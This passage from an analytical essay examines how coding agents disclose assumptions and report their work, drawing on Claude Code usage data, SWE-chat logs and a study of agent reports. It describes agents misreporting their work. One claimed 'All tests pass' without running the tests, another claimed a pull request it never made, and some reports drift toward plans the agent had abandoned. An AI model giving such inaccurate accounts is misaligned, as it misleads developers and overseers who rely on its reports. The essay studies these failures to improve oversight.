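Only the first and third reasons on the left clearly involve details the user left open, and together they account for about half of the stops. An agent that stops because it needs a password, for example, isn't choosing between acceptable readings of a request.

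Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree with Anthropic in *SWE-chat*. They collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, and found that agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, where a turn is a user's message and the work that follows it. In another 45.7%, they objected to what the agent had done, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure.

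The two findings are compatible because Anthropic compares rates, while Baumann and colleagues describe how common questions are overall. Suppose an agent handles 900 simple turns and asks a question in 2% of them, then handles 100 complex turns and asks in 5%:

900 × 2% + 100 × 5% = 18 + 5 = 23 questions

The agent asks questions two and a half times as often on complex turns, but 97.7% of all turns contain no question. Anthropic's newer users interrupted in about 5% of turns and its experienced users in about 9%, so an agent can ask more often than users interrupt and still ask in only a small share of turns.

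The samples also differ. Anthropic's covers everyone who used Claude Code interactively, while SWE-chat covers early adopters who work in public and installed a logging tool. These early adopters are probably unusual in other ways too, and the most common type among them was an expert who corrects the agent in detail. SWE-chat also includes other companies' agents, but about 69% of its data comes from Claude Code, so differences between products can explain only part of the gap.

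Anthropic interprets its result as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. It adds that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude Code proposes a plan before acting, may affect the numbers. An agent that notices missing details would be expected to ask more often on complex tasks, because those tasks have more of them. But if the most complex tasks have five times as many missing details as the simplest ones, an agent that asks only twice as often is asking about a smaller share of them.

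### Questions that nobody asked

Neither dataset shows how many assumptions the agents made without asking. In HiL-Bench, researchers could calculate what share of the gaps an agent asked about because they had put the gaps into the tasks. Nobody has counted the gaps in half a million ordinary requests. When an agent asked no question, the request may have been complete, or the agent may have filled in several details without mentioning them.

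Counting turns also hides how much work each one contains. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Each counts as one turn, although an agent has far more opportunities to make assumptions in 45 minutes than in 45 seconds.

Users' objections are an unreliable measure of the assumptions that agents make. Some must come from people discovering an assumption they disagree with, but a developer who writes "this is wrong" may have found an ordinary bug. Counting objections also misses the assumptions that users never discovered, which disclosure is supposed to reveal.

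Users supervise coding agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40% by their 750th session, while interruptions also became more frequent. Anthropic concludes that users switch from approving each action to stepping in when something looks wrong, and it argues against rules that would require approval for every action. But an agent that ranks customers by the wrong measure doesn't look wrong while it works, so this kind of supervision relies heavily on what the agent tells the user.

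SWE-chat suggests that many developers also have little other contact with the code. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. This code introduced about 3.8 times as many security flaws per line as code that people wrote themselves. The comparison doesn't adjust for the difficulty of the work, and security scanners don't distinguish bad assumptions from slips. But a developer might catch choices like MD5 by reading the code.

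### Four claims about 59 actions

Most users read the agent's closing message. The Model Spec tells models to be open about anything in their actions that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. If there is a lot to report, the model should summarise the main points and offer a more detailed record on request.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work these messages cover. They used an earlier release of SWE-chat with 5,851 sessions, so their results aren't independent of those of Baumann and colleagues. In 5,115 sessions, they could compare the final message with a log of the agent's actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command. They split each message into separate claims, matched each claim to at most one action, and calculated the share of actions left out:

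omission = 1 − (actions matched to a claim ÷ all actions)

On average, the reports omitted 90.6% of the actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims.

The result sounds alarming, but much of it follows from the difference in length. Because each claim can match only one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions can cover at most

4 ÷ 59 ≈ 6.8%

of them, even if every claim is accurate. "Updated the date format in all twelve templates" describes twelve edits and counts as one. The average is above 6.8% because some sessions were short enough for a few claims to cover a good part of the log.

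A second test has the same limitation. The researchers gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct which types of action the agent had taken. Its median F1 score was 0.143, but even a perfectly accurate list of four actions out of 59 would score only about 0.13, with a precision of 1 and a recall of 4 ÷ 59. The researchers also told the model not to add actions that a competent agent would plausibly have taken, whereas a developer would assume that the agent read a file before editing it.

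A complete report would be too long to be practical. In the median session it would have 59 entries, which would take about five minutes to read at five seconds each. Many entries would be searches and file reads that involved no choice the user cares about.

Leaving out actions is also different from leaving out assumptions. Suppose the sales manager's agent takes 59 actions, mostly opening customer records and sending emails, and then writes, "I emailed the fifty customers with the highest revenue since January, after refunds." This sentence discloses three assumptions but mentions very few of the actions. A list of all 59 actions might include "ranked the customers" and disclose no assumptions. One action can also involve several assumptions, as Wu found with short programs, or none. The 9.4% therefore doesn't measure the share of assumptions the agents disclosed, which could be higher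 or lower.

The reports were slightly less complete, by 1.6 percentage points, when the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. That difference is far too small for a user to treat an incomplete report as a warning.

### When the agent drops its plan

In 2,646 of the sessions, the agent had stated a plan that the researchers could compare with the log. They measured how far it departed from the plan as

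divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) ÷ |P|

Divergence is 1 − LCS ÷ |P|, where |P| is the number of steps in the plan P, and LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both P and the log L, with other steps allowed in between. If the plan is to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but the agent only reads the file and runs the tests, the divergence is 1 − 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.33. Divergence averaged 0.36, and agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps.

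Both figures are rough. The researchers sorted every step into one of six types, such as reading or writing, so an agent that planned to edit one file but edited a different one could still count as having followed its plan. A language model extracted the plans, and 33 of the 171 steps checked by hand weren't stated in the agent's text, so some of the steps counted as abandoned were never planned.

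Developers were no more likely to change an agent's code later if the agent had departed from its plan. Agents often have good reasons to depart, since they write many of their plans before they have read all the relevant files. But a user who learned of an assumption from the plan can be misled if the agent then drops it. If the agent planned to rank by revenue but used orders because the revenue data was incomplete, the manager still thinks her list is ranked by revenue.

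The final report should correct that belief. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether reports resemble the plan more than the work by subtracting one similarity from another:

repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|

Here R is the sequence of steps in the report. Suppose the plan is to read, edit and test, but the agent only reads and edits, then reports that it edited and tested. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so repair is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Across 2,327 sessions the median was zero, so reports in general didn't match the plan more closely than the log. But repair rose with divergence (a correlation of 0.55), and the researchers conclude that reports move closer to the plan when the agent has abandoned it.

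Part of this pattern follows from how repair is measured. Repair can be above zero only if the agent departs from the plan, because when the agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence the report shares with the plan is also in the log. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report, but that doesn't remove this effect. The drift may well be real, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it appears.

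### "All tests pass"

Agents sometimes report work that doesn't appear in the log. In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass", but it had only read files and searched through the tests without running them. In another, an agent said it had created a pull request (a proposal to merge new code into a project), but it had only inspected an automated check and read some files.

It is unclear how common such claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used simple matching rules to classify claims and a language model to judge those the rules couldn't place. Together, these methods labelled 35.3% of all claims unsupported. The researchers then checked 99 of the model's judgements by hand. The model had found support for 66 of these claims but the human check for only 36, and the two agreed barely more often than chance would predict. The researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the 35.3%.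 The hand-checked sample can't provide a replacement figure, because it included only claims the rules couldn't place, which are probably harder to support.

A claim can be true even if the log doesn't support it. For example, the developer might have run the tests in another window. About a third of all claims described outcomes, such as a fixed bug, and a list of actions often can't confirm those.

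Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions that found seven recurring kinds of misunderstanding between developers and agents, one of which concerned how agents report their progress. Most incidents made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust without causing damage, and most of the visibly resolved incidents required the developer to correct the agent.

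Overclaiming is different from making a silent assumption. An agent that reports "I emailed your top fifty customers" could be accurate and still not disclose that it ranked customers by revenue rather than by number of orders. A tool that catches every false claim would not flag that report.

### Recorded, declared and inferred

Evidence about an agent's assumptions comes in three forms, which are easy to confuse. The table applies them to the sales manager's request.

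| Evidence | Example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the log | The agent ran a query that sorts customers by revenue | The query ran in this form |
| Declared by the agent | "I emailed your top fifty customers" | What the agent told the manager |
| Inferred by a reviewer | The agent took "top" to mean revenue, though she might have meant orders | An assumption, if the reviewer has understood the request correctly |

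No entry in a log is labelled as an assumption. To find an assumption, a reviewer has to compare the query with the request, notice that the request didn't specify a measure, and judge that another measure would have been acceptable. Two reviewers with the same log can disagree about this, especially if only one of them knows how the company normally ranks its customers.

Many of the field results are also inferences. Software can directly record the length of a turn or the number of actions, but Claude judged how complex each task was and why Claude Code had stopped, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions. Baumann and colleagues used language models to classify users' objections, after checking the models against human labels. Such judgments can distort results. In the failed check of unsupported claims, a model that was too lenient in judging the agent's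 claims nearly doubled the number with apparent support.

An agent's reasoning could help a reviewer tell whether the agent missed a gap or noticed it and kept quiet, as agents often did in Ambig-DS. Everyday logs contain little of this reasoning. In the release that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, only 11.5% of sessions had any, and the passages had a median length of 40 characters, which suggests that they were summaries. OpenAI also doesn't show users the full reasoning of some of its models, partly because it may include unaligned content and partly for competitive reasons.

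### Better reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose three changes to the screens on which people review an agent's work:

- Show the plan and the log next to the report, so that the agent's own account isn't the only one.
- Link each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and mark those without one. "All tests pass" would get a warning if the agent never ran the tests.
- Show which planned steps the agent carried out, and which of its actions weren't in the plan.

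They haven't tested any of these, and their study had no participants. The second looks most useful because it directs the reader to particular claims instead of giving them more to read. Other researchers have already built tools that link claims to evidence. It's unclear whether people would catch more mistakes, since the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built hardly improved accuracy.

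The plan, log and report would not reliably reveal a silent assumption. The manager's plan might contain "rank customers", the log might contain a query that ranked them, and the report might truthfully state that the agent had ranked them. All three would match, but none would show that orders were an alternative. Fang and colleagues' add-on for Claude Code comes closer because it searches the finished code for decisions that the agent's own account left out, but nobody has yet shown that it helps developers in ordinary work.

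For most coding work, a better report at the end is still early enough, because developers can usually undo what the agent did. Of the 355,942 actions in the earlier SWE-chat release, 0.3% matched a pattern for commands that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a whole folder, which is still about one for every five sessions. On Anthropic's platform for outside developers, where about half of agents' actions are in software engineering, 0.8% of all actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of emailing a customer. The sales manager therefore needs to see the line about revenue before the agent sends the fifty emails.
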